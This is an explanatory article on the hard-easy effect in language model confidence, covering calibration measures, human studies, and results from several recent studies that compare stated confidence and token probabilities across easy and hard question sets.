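# The Hard-Easy Effect in Language Model Confidence

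## What is the hard-easy effect, and how is it measured in a language model?

The hard-easy effect is people's tendency to overestimate their accuracy on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones. Researchers have found the same pattern in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

For example, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o several sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4o answered 36% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, it answered 93% correctly, but its average confidence was lower, at 79%.

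The samples are small, 86 logic questions and 173 reading questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that all eleven models in their study had answered in a usable form. The 95% margin of error is about ten points for accuracy on the logic questions and four for accuracy on the reading questions. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 50 and 14 points, so sampling error cannot explain them.

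### Calibration, overconfidence and expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because a wrong answer given with 80% confidence may be one of the 20% expected to be wrong. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of .7 to a statement that proves false. That person has not necessarily made an error, but clearly would have if they had assigned .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 had proved true.

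Overconfidence is a signed difference, which one computes over a whole set of questions:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive value means the model is overconfident, and a negative value means it is underconfident. GPT-4o's value is +50 points on the logic puzzles and −14 points on the reading questions.

Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

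ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in bin m. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.50 on the logic puzzles and 0.15 on the reading questions. ECE has no sign, so these values don't show that GPT-4o was overconfident on one set and underconfident on the other.

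ECE also needs a lot of data, because the answers have to fill every bin. Lichtenstein and colleagues ran preliminary simulations of a badly calibrated person, who says .2 when the correct probability is .35 and .8 when it is .7. On a test of 100 questions, the probability that this person would appear perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half.

Average overconfidence has a different weakness, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones, with a mean confidence of 70% on each set. It gets 55% of the hard questions and 85% of the easy ones right, so it is 15 points overconfident on the hard questions and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones. Over all 200 questions, its accuracy and mean confidence are both 70%, so its average overconfidence is zero.

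ECE may also miss the problem. If the model wrote "70%" for every question, all 200 answers would fall into one bin, 140 of them would be right, and the ECE would be zero. The model would be perfectly calibrated by the definition above, yet still show the full hard-easy effect. In an example from Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a person is 60% confident on half the questions and 100% confident on the other half, and gets 80% right in both halves. Average overconfidence is again zero, but the ECE is 20 points. Finding the hard-easy effect therefore requires separating hard questions from easy ones and computing overconfidence for each group.

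### Where the confidence number comes from

There are two common ways to get a confidence number out of a language model.

Stated confidence, which much of the literature calls verbalized confidence, is the probability of being right that the model writes in its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues told the model to reason in no more than 100 words, name the best option, and then write a probability for every option, with the probabilities adding up to 1. When they did not add up to 1, the researchers divided each by the total. The model's stated confidence is the probability it gives the option it chose. In their sample reply to an LSAT scheduling puzzle, option B gets 0.40, option D gets 0.38, and the other three options share the remaining 0.22. The stated confidence in B is low, but it is still twice the 0.20 probability that a blind guess among five options would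 be right.

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character), and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. To measure token probability on a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probabilities of A, B, C and so on at the point where the answer letter is due. Some probability goes to tokens that are not answers, so the researcher divides each letter's probability by the sum over all the letters. If A has 0.60, the other letters together have 0.35, and all other tokens have 0.05, then the token probability of A is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63.

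The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Michael and colleagues could compare the two kinds of confidence in only three of their eleven models, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Even for GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers counted any option outside those five as having a probability of zero.

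A more serious problem appears when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the text contains a sentence like "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was doubtful. The token probability then mostly measures whether the final letter matches the sentence before it. For this reason Michael and colleagues, whose prompts asked for reasoning, moved their token probabilities to an appendix and based their main results on stated confidence.

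The two numbers are also meant to represent different things. Stated confidence is an explicit estimate of the chance of being right, though the estimate may be poor. Token probability is the chance that the model writes a particular letter, and researchers have to test whether this matches the chance that the letter is correct.

### What counts as a hard question

In this research, "hard" can mean two things. Under own-accuracy difficulty, a question or test is hard if the tested model often gets it wrong. Independent difficulty is determined without using that model's results. A researcher can build it into the question or measure it by how well people or other models do.

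The two can differ, because difficulty depends on who is answering. The LSAT puzzles were hard for GPT-4o in the own-accuracy sense. GPT-o3 is a reasoning model, meaning OpenAI trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering. It got 96.5% of the same 86 puzzles right.

The choice of difficulty measure matters because own-accuracy difficulty uses the same answers both to label a question as hard and to score the model's confidence on it. A run of bad luck can therefore make a question look hard and the model look overconfident. Independent difficulty avoids this double use, so an effect that remains under it needs another explanation.

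### The hard-easy slope

The hard-easy slope measures the strength of the effect as a single number, so that models can be compared. It is the coefficient from regressing overconfidence on difficulty, or how much overconfidence rises when difficulty rises by one unit. If difficulty is measured as the share of wrong answers and there are only two groups of questions, the slope is the difference in overconfidence between the groups divided by their difference in accuracy.

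The table keeps the accuracy figures from the earlier example, 55% on hard questions and 85% on easy ones, and varies only the confidence.

| Confidence, hard questions | Confidence, easy questions | Overconfidence, hard | Overconfidence, easy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 95% | +10 points | +10 points | 0 |
| 62.5% | 77.5% | +7.5 points | −7.5 points | 0.5 |
| 70% | 70% | +15 points | −15 points | 1 |

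With a slope of 0, confidence falls as fast as accuracy does, and there is no hard-easy effect. With a slope of 0.5, confidence falls half as fast as accuracy, and with a slope of 1, it does not change with difficulty. The slope measures only how confidence responds to difficulty, so a model that is overconfident by ten points at every difficulty level still has a slope of 0, as the second row shows.

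Values above 1 are also possible. GPT-4o's overconfidence differs by 63 points between the logic puzzles and the reading questions, and its accuracy differs by 57, which gives a slope of about 1.1. The slope exceeds 1 because GPT-4o was more confident on the test where it did worse. This figure compares only two tests, which differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues also estimated the slope on their own task, for which they could calculate each question's difficulty in advance from life-expectancy tables. Across the eleven models, the slope ranged from 0.05 to almost exactly 1.

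### The effect in people

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to the effect in their 1977 paper *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* They gave people questions with two possible answers. Each person chose an answer and then gave the probability that it was right, from .5 for a pure guess to 1.0 for certainty.

Two of the tasks were nearly impossible. In one, people looked at 12 drawings by children and judged whether each came from Europe or Asia. Plous reports that they were right 53% of the time, with an average confidence of 68%. In the other, people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, with an average confidence of 65%.

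General-knowledge questions covered a wider range of difficulty. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that, across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (.91), but its range was less than half as wide. These ranges imply that people were at least 22 percentage points overconfident on the hardest set and at least 6 points underconfident on the easiest.

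Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that overconfidence in their experiments gave way to underconfidence at about 80% correct. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put the crossover in the same experiments at about 75%. They also list two other names for the effect, Ferrell and McGoey's "discriminability effect" (1980) and Griffin and Tversky's "difficulty effect" (1992).

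In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff mostly sorted questions by how many of their own participants got them right, which is the human version of own-accuracy difficulty. As a check, they used questions from an older, mixed test to make a hard test and an easy test of 50 questions each, and gave these to new groups of 48 and 45 people. The results were essentially the same as before.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, concluded that sorting questions into easy and hard by how well people answered them inflates the hard-easy effect, and they designed an experiment to avoid this inflation. Each of its 500 questions asked people to compare two quantities, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami. The closer the two numbers, the harder the question should be, so before looking at any answers, the researchers labeled the half with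 the larger ratios between the quantities easy and the other half hard. People got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones, which supported the labels.

The effect persisted. Of the 12 participants without training in judging probabilities, 10 were underconfident on the easy questions, although the group was overconfident on the test as a whole. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured the effect with a "sensitivity ratio", the change in mean confidence between the easy and hard questions divided by the change in accuracy. This ratio is 1 minus the hard-easy slope. The untrained participants had an average ratio of .37, or a slope of 0.63. Fifteen people who had earlier practised with feedback on their calibration did no better, with a ratio of .30, or a slope of 0.70. Eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, had a ratio of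 .60, which is still a slope of 0.40.

### Three readings of the pattern

The same pattern in a language model has three possible explanations. It may be a sorting artifact, which appears because the researcher grouped the questions by the same results used to score the model's confidence. It may be sensible caution. A model that cannot tell which questions are hard does well to give all of them a confidence near its average success rate, which will be too high for the hard questions and too low for the easy ones. Or it may be a real failure to respond to difficulty, where the difficulty is clear from the question but the model's confidence still does not fall far enough.

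## Do the confidence levels that models state show the effect?

Language models state far too much confidence on tests where they get most answers wrong, and this recurs across models, tests and ways of asking for confidence. Results on easy tests are less consistent. When models get more than 90% of answers right, some prompts produce clear underconfidence and others produce almost none.

### Eleven models on six tests

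The GPT-4o figures in the previous section come from a larger comparison by Michael and colleagues, who tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025, five of them reasoning models and six chat models. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses. All the models received the same prompts, and all except GPT-o3 ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. OpenAI allows GPT-o3 to run only at temperature 1.

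The six tests differ in subject and in format:

- BoolQ consists of true-or-false trivia questions.
- SciQ consists of science questions with four options.
- SAT-EN consists of the reading questions from the SAT, also with four options.
- LSAT-AR consists of the logic puzzles from the LSAT, with five options.
- HaluEval gives the model a question with a ready-made answer and asks how likely the answer is to be right.
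- LifeEval is the life-expectancy task mentioned in the previous section.

Across all six tests, Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, or 9 points of overconfidence. Their appendix tables imply lower levels, about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy when each test is weighted by its number of questions, but the same 9-point gap. The average depends heavily on the choice of tests, since BoolQ and HaluEval supply more than two thirds of the questions. The hard-easy effect appears only in the results for individual tests.

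The table gives accuracy and mean stated confidence, in percent, for the six chat models on the four tests that have ordinary right and wrong answers. Accuracy is the first number in each cell.

| Model | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT-EN | LSAT-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 78 / 90 | 94 / 84 | 88 / 68 | 29 / 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83 / 93 | 97 / 87 | 95 / 73 | 35 / 64 |
| GPT-4o | 85 / 93 | 97 / 92 | 93 / 79 | 36 / 86 |
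| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 / 99 | 97 / 93 | 99 / 89 | 97 / 97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79 / 91 | 95 / 95 | 92 / 86 | 38 / 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 / 86 | 91 / 95 | 84 / 86 | 34 / 89 |
| Average | 80 / 92 | 95 / 91 | 92 / 80 | 45 / 82 |

Five of the six models got about a third of the logic puzzles right, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 29 to 55 points. On the reading questions, where accuracy averaged 92%, five of the six were underconfident by 6 to 22 points. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, was the smallest model in the study and was slightly overconfident on all the easy tests. The five reasoning models were also underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN.

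Claude Haiku 3 shows the effect most plainly. Its mean confidence was nearly the same on the logic puzzles (67.4%) and the reading questions (67.5%), but its accuracy was 29% on the puzzles and 88% on the reading questions. Its hard-easy slope between these two tests is almost exactly 1, so its average confidence did not indicate which test was harder for it.

Michael and colleagues call this comparison across tests post hoc. They chose the tests to cover different kinds of task and learned which ones were hard for the models only from the results. The preregistration therefore protects this comparison less than it protects the planned analyses.

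### Problems with comparing the tests

HaluEval doesn't belong in the comparison, although Michael and colleagues list it with the logic puzzles as a task on which models were overconfident. Instead of answering questions, the model receives a prepared answer, presented as one it has already given, and states the probability that this answer is correct. After cleaning, 52.12% of the prepared answers were true. The "accuracy" on HaluEval is this fixed share, so it is the same for every model, however well the model can tell true answers from false ones.

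On HaluEval, a model that gave 100% confidence to every true answer and 0% to every false one would have a mean confidence of 52%. GPT-o3 averaged 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, which means that it endorsed nearly every answer the researchers attributed to it. This shows that it trusted those answers too much, but not how confidence changes with difficulty.

The four tests differ in how the models stated their confidence. On BoolQ, the model reasoned, answered "true" or "false", and gave one number for its chance of being right. On the other three tests, SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, it gave a probability for every option. Both tests that showed underconfidence were among these three. On BoolQ, ten of the eleven models were overconfident, and GPT-o3 was again the exception.

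Asking a model for a probability on every option may lower the confidence it states in the one it chooses. Michael and colleagues print a sample reply to the question of what the powerhouse of the cell is. The reply gives mitochondria 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 among three answers that anyone who knows a little biology would rule out. A model that always gives 2% to each of three other options can't state more than 94% confidence in its answer. This alone would make it underconfident on a test where it gets 97% right.

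Difficulty cannot explain all the differences between BoolQ and the reading questions. Claude Haiku 3 was 10 points more accurate on the reading questions than on BoolQ, yet its confidence was 22 points lower. If confidence merely responded too weakly to difficulty, it would have been slightly higher on the reading questions. Something else about the reading test must have lowered it, possibly the format, the subject or the number of options. Reading questions also often have a second option that a careful reader could defend. These data can't separate the possible causes.

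Format doesn't explain the whole pattern either. LSAT-AR and SAT-EN both used option probabilities, with nearly the same prompt, but the models were heavily overconfident on LSAT-AR. The change from underconfidence to overconfidence therefore occurs even among tests that ask for confidence in the same way. Easy tests with option probabilities also don't always produce underconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 97% of the logic puzzles and had a mean confidence of 97%.

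Another weakness is that Michael and colleagues dropped many logic puzzles because they kept only questions for which every model gave a usable answer. They kept 995 of 1,000 questions on SciQ but only 86 of 230 on LSAT-AR, the logic puzzle set. Those 86 may be easier or harder than the 144 they dropped.

This loss is unlikely to have caused the overconfidence on the puzzles. GPT-4o got 31 of the 86 remaining puzzles right. Even if it had solved all 144 dropped puzzles, its accuracy on the full set would have been 76%, about 10 points below its mean confidence on the remaining 86. The same calculation leaves both Llama models overconfident by 13 points or more. It assumes that the models would have been equally confident on the dropped puzzles, but it also gives them the highest possible accuracy on those puzzles.

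### School and expert science questions

Michael and colleagues changed the subject, the format and the difficulty together. A better comparison keeps the subject and the prompt constant and changes the level of the questions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in physics, chemistry and biology. Its high school and college questions come from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and its expert questions come from GPQA, a set written by people who hold or are working toward a doctorate.

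They tested Meta's Llama 3 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all from 2024. Their plain prompt told the model to read the question, answer it and report its confidence in the answer. They also tried several other ways of obtaining confidence, including one of their own in which they asked for the model's confidence without an answer.

These are GPT-4o's results with the plain prompt. Each cell lists accuracy in percent, followed by expected calibration error in percentage points.

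| Subject | High school | College | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 72.0 / 20.6 | 67.0 / 25.3 | 43.3 / 43.4 |
| Chemistry | 79.0 / 12.5 | 59.0 / 31.1 | 35.0 / 48.5 |
| Biology | 94.8 / 2.9 | 95.7 / 4.0 | 68.6 / 20.1 |

The calibration error grew as accuracy fell, from 2.9 points on high school biology to 48.5 on expert chemistry. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with errors of 2.1 and 2.3 points on high school biology and 50.7 and 51.8 on expert chemistry.

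These ECE values don't by themselves show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. On expert chemistry, however, at least part of GPT-4o's error must be overconfidence. It was right 35% of the time, and confidence can't go below zero, so underconfidence could account for at most 35 points of its ECE of 48.5.

Stronger evidence comes from four more models, for which Xu and colleagues report average confidence. On expert physics with the plain prompt, Meta's Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 32.2%, a mean confidence of 82.1% and an ECE of 49.9 points. The ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, which is possible only if no confidence bin was underconfident, because an underconfident bin would add to the ECE while lowering the difference. For the other three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 90B and Mixtral 8x7B, the ECE matches this difference to within a tenth of a point. They were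 right on 33% to 40% of the questions, with mean confidences of 83% to 99%.

If GPT-4o's errors on chemistry were also all due to overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 91.5% on the high school questions and 83.5% on the expert questions. Its confidence would then have fallen by 8 points while its accuracy fell by 44, which gives a hard-easy slope of about 0.8.

On easy questions, the models were less underconfident than those Michael and colleagues studied. In high school and college biology, where the three main models got 87% to 96% right, the ECE ranged from 1.4 to 4.2 points. Average underconfidence or overconfidence cannot exceed the ECE, so either was at most 4.2 points. The chat models in the study by Michael and colleagues had similar accuracy on the SAT reading questions but were underconfident by 12 points on average.

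Accuracy in this study depended on the subject as well as the level of schooling. GPT-4o did far better on college biology than on high school physics, so level is only a rough guide to what is hard for a model. Still, the calibration error averaged over the three subjects rose from high school to college to expert questions for each of the three main models. For GPT-4o, the averages were 12, 20 and 37 points.

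### Why Xu and colleagues call models less sensitive than people

Xu and colleagues compared the models with the participants in a 2008 study by the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy. They plotted confidence against accuracy for each group of questions and fitted a regression line to the points. Perfect calibration would put the points on a diagonal. The line for people rises less steeply than that, which is the ordinary hard-easy effect, and with the plain prompt the models' lines are flatter still. For instance, Llama 3 70B's accuracy ranged from 31% to 90% across the nine groups of questions. Its mean confidence was about 81% on the hardest group, if the error there was all overconfidence, and can't have been above about 92% on any group.

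Different materials may explain part of this contrast. Xu and colleagues could not obtain Moore and Healy's questions, so the people and the models answered different ones. The tasks also differed. Moore and Healy's participants estimated their score on a whole quiz, while models given the plain prompt stated their confidence in a single answer. After seeing ten questions, a person has more evidence of how hard the set is than a model that considers one answer.

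Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the models a version of the human task, in which they answered ten questions and then estimated how many they had answered correctly. GPT-4o improved on the hard questions, and its ECE on expert chemistry fell from 48.5 points to 30.6. Claude 3 Sonnet did not improve, and its ECE on expert chemistry was 52.8 points. Making the task more like the human one did not remove the overconfidence.

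The result also holds for open-ended questions. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 factual questions from each of two sets. On the easier set, NQ-open, it was right 74% of the time, with a mean confidence of 77%. On the harder set, SimpleQA, it was right 31% of the time, but its mean confidence rose to 87%. The slope between the two sets is about 1.2. GPT-4o was well calibrated on the easier set and 56 points overconfident on the harder one, so the effect here comes entirely from overconfidence on the harder questions.

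### Trivia questions that become easier

The comparisons so far use different questions for the hard and easy conditions. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the difficulty within each question. It contains 243 trivia questions, each a series of at least five sentences that give clues to the same answer, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones. Players may interrupt at any time to answer but lose points for interrupting with a wrong answer, so they have to judge when they know enough.

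The researchers held live matches in which 17 human teams played against one another and against GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The models interrupted with wrong answers more often than people did, especially early in a question, when they had seen few clues. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the right answer less than half the time until they had seen at least 90% of the clues, while people's accuracy rose faster.

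Sung and colleagues also collected data outside the matches on how often people and models would interrupt a question when their current answer was right. Through most of a question, people would interrupt more than half the time, and models less than 45% of the time. As the clues became easier, people with the right answer grew more willing to interrupt, while models grew less willing. They conclude that models are overconfident in wrong answers and underconfident in right ones.

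This resembles the hard-easy effect but is a different finding, because it groups answers by whether they are right rather than grouping questions by difficulty. A player who gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but will still look overconfident on the wrong answers and underconfident on the right ones. The early wrong interruptions are more relevant to the effect, since the early clues are hard by design.

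The early interruptions are limited evidence about stated confidence for two reasons. A model interrupted when confidence calculated from its token probabilities, rather than confidence it stated, crossed a threshold. The researchers had set that threshold using people's play on older and easier trivia questions, and a different threshold would have produced more or fewer interruptions from the same model.

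The writers also saw the answers and confidence of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, as they wrote the clues. They were told to keep its answer wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence and encouraged to write early clues that drew a confident wrong answer. This selects for overconfidence on the hard clues, at least in GPT-3.5 and probably in related models such as GPT-4.

Sung and colleagues collected stated confidence from six models but report only summary scores. The ECE ranged from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for the Mistral model. These scores combine easy and hard clues, so GRACE provides little evidence for the effect in stated confidence.

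### Evidence from 2026

The models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025. Several papers from 2026 add evidence on parts of the effect. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The main models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, where blind guessing would give 10%. Their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. These averages exclude prompt versions for which the scoring program could read fewer than 80% of the stated confidences, so they describe models that mostly followed the instructions. The test is too hard to show the other half of the effect, which is underconfidence on easy questions.

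*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can tell which questions are hard. The study gave models 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics and asked for the probability that they would answer each one correctly, without asking for a solution. It measured a problem's difficulty by how often other models failed on it. The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and difficulty was 0.39 on one set and 0.29 on the other, where 1 would mean that the two put the problems in the same order and 0 that they are unrelated.

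Some of this weakness could come from noise in the measure of difficulty, which is based on only seven other models. But on the set with the 0.29 correlation, two separate groups of four models agreed quite well on which problems were hard (a correlation of 0.85), so the stated probabilities missed much of the real variation in difficulty. Because these correlations compare only the order of the numbers, Bao and colleagues' results can't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident on the easiest or hardest problems.

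*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, supports the same conclusion. The models rated the difficulty of each task. They recognized the very hardest tasks as hard, but on the rest their ratings barely tracked their success rate. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on the tasks the models had rated easy. Difficulty ratings aren't probabilities of being right, so they don't measure the hard-easy effect directly, but a model that can't rank tasks by difficulty can hardly adjust its confidence to that difficulty.

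Stated confidence can nevertheless partly distinguish a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, even among tasks of equal difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports results from nine benchmarks and four models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. With difficulty held constant, the chance that a correct attempt had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one was 0.74 on average, compared with 0.5 for random numbers. This measures only how the models rank their attempts, so a model could get the same result and still state 90% confidence on average for tasks where it succeeds a third of the time.

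### How the wording changes the result on easy questions

Xu and colleagues gave their additional models the same questions with different prompts, which directly tests whether it matters how confidence is requested. One prompt asked for the model's best guesses and the probability that each was correct, much like the option probabilities that Michael and colleagues used. Another was the quiz version, which gave the model ten questions and asked it to estimate how many it got right.

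Llama 3.2 90B got 93.6% of college biology questions right with both prompts, but its confidence depended on the prompt's wording. Its mean confidence was 82.8%, about 11 points too low, when it gave probabilities for its best guesses, and 95.7%, about 2 points too high, when it estimated its score on ten questions.

On the hard expert physics questions, the wording of the prompt changed the amount of overconfidence but never removed it. Llama 3.2 90B was overconfident by 34 and 38 points with the same two prompts, and by 43 points with the plain prompt. The other three additional models were overconfident by at least 42 points with all three prompts.

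Some models remain overconfident on easier material even when asked for probabilities on several guesses. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B were all overconfident on high school biology with this prompt. They answered between 66% and 85% of the questions correctly, a smaller share than Llama 3.2 90B did, so the questions were harder for them.

The evidence is therefore stronger for overconfidence on hard questions than for underconfidence on easy ones. Overconfidence appears on logic puzzles, expert science and open-ended factual questions, and it is often 40 points or more, far more than changing the prompt removes in these comparisons. Michael and colleagues found underconfidence on easy questions in ten of eleven models on both SciQ and SAT-EN, but they asked for option probabilities in both tests. Xu and colleagues found at most about 4 points of underconfidence when they asked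 their three main models how confident they were.

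## Do token probabilities show the effect too?

Token probabilities from chat models are also less well calibrated on hard questions than on easy ones. The evidence is thinner than for stated confidence, because few studies separate hard questions from easy ones, and those that do mostly report ECE, which doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Models not yet trained to act as assistants seem much better calibrated, even on some hard tests.

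### What a token probability measures

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question with a token probability of 0.70. Whether such answers are right 70% of the time depends on how developers trained the model.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Researchers call the result a base model. Pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If B comes next in 70% of similar cases and the model gives it a probability of q, the average penalty is at least

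−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.7, so pretraining rewards probabilities that match frequencies.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of instructions and good replies, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that B is right with probability 0.7 and the only other option with probability 0.3. The average reward is then

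0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is largest when q is 1. Always writing B earns 0.70 on average, while writing B 70% of the time earns only 0.58.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that token probabilities should not be read as confidence. A model could correctly state that B has a 70% chance of being right and still write B every time. The token probability of B would then be a poor estimate of accuracy, even though always writing B is the best way to answer.

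### Base models on hard and easy tests

The best-known evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read the probability each model assigned to each letter. On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often the options were right. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

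That result pools all the tasks, and good calibration over a pool can hide a hard-easy effect, as in the earlier example of a model that gives 70% to every question. Kadavath and colleagues also plotted each task's ECE against its accuracy and found no noticeable correlation. If these models had been as overconfident on hard tasks as chat models are in their stated confidence, ECE should have been clearly higher on those tasks.

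The plot does not rule out a milder effect. If a model is overconfident on hard tasks and equally underconfident on easy ones, its ECE is high at both ends and low in the middle, which a correlation can miss. Each task also mixes easier and harder questions, so the plot would not show an effect within tasks.

Results for single tests give more direct evidence. On LogiQA, a logical reasoning test that was hard for these models, the large models were still well calibrated. The calibration curve includes options the model rejected, but any option with a probability above 50% must be its first choice. The upper half of the curve therefore suggests that the model's confident answers were right about as often as their probabilities implied.

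When Kadavath and colleagues made questions harder by replacing the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. However, the models were strongly biased against choosing that option, which could explain the poor calibration without any general failure to adjust confidence to difficulty.

### What post-training changes

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF versions of their models and found them poorly calibrated, although one adjustment that flattened all the probabilities largely fixed this on three tests.

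Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six newer models on MMLU questions. They read the probabilities of the answer letters, without any written reasoning, and gave the tuned models the questions in their usual chat format. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE in percentage points.

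| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 / 6.6 | 69.1 / 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 / 5.7 | 79.3 / 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 / 4.3 | 73.0 / 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 / 4.0 | 83.2 / 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 / 6.2 | 58.1 / 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 / 10.3 | 74.5 / 24.5 |

Tuning raised accuracy in every model, but average ECE rose from about 6 points to 22. Most of the increase remained when the researchers gave the tuned models the same plain prompt as the base models, so the chat format was not the main cause.

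These results don't separate hard questions from easy ones, but they do include models with different accuracy on the same test. In all three families, the smaller tuned model was less accurate than the larger one, and its ECE was 6 to 18 points higher. Before tuning, the two Llama models differed in ECE by less than a point, as did the two Qwen models, and the smaller Gemma model had the lower ECE. One would expect this pattern if post-training produces most of the hard-easy effect in token probabilities. The evidence is weak, though, because smaller models differ from larger ones in more than accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, so the values may not be comparable with an ECE for chosen answers only.

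*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports a similar change on questions about cause and effect. The base model Pythia 7B had an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for Dolly 7B, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia. The least accurate models in the study were the best calibrated, which is possible because a model that cannot answer a question may spread its probability evenly over the options. One exception was a Qwen model labeled as a base model, with confidence above 95% and accuracy of 32.8%. Pretraining alone may therefore not guarantee good calibration, although the study's calibration plots group Qwen with the instruction-tuned models.

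### School and expert science questions

Xu and colleagues directly compared difficulty levels, but only for one tuned model, Llama 3 70B. They asked the model to state its confidence on the school, college and expert science questions, and they also used the probability of the first token in its reply as a second measure of confidence. Written reasoning could not affect this second measure because none can come before the first token.

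Each cell below gives the model's accuracy in percent on the token-probability test, the ECE of its token probabilities, and the ECE of its stated confidence with the plain prompt. Accuracy on the stated-confidence test differed by up to about 7 points.

| Subject | High school | College | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61.3 / 17.7 / 28.4 | 55.0 / 16.4 / 32.8 | 38.3 / 25.5 / 47.0 |
| Chemistry | 67.5 / 11.5 / 20.7 | 52.0 / 23.6 / 29.9 | 29.4 / 28.6 / 50.7 |
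| Biology | 87.1 / 5.2 / 2.1 | 90.7 / 7.7 / 1.4 | 61.4 / 14.2 / 29.9 |

Both kinds of confidence had larger errors on harder questions. Averaged over the three subjects, the ECE of the token probabilities rose from 11 points at high school level to 16 at college level and 23 at expert level. For stated confidence, the averages were 17, 21 and 43 points. Token probabilities had the smaller error everywhere except in high school and college biology, the two easiest sets.

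Much of the ECE of 28.6 on expert chemistry fairly clearly comes from overconfidence. When four letters share nearly all the probability, the most likely one has at least about 25%. The model was right 29.4% of the time, so its average underconfidence could have been at most about 4 points.

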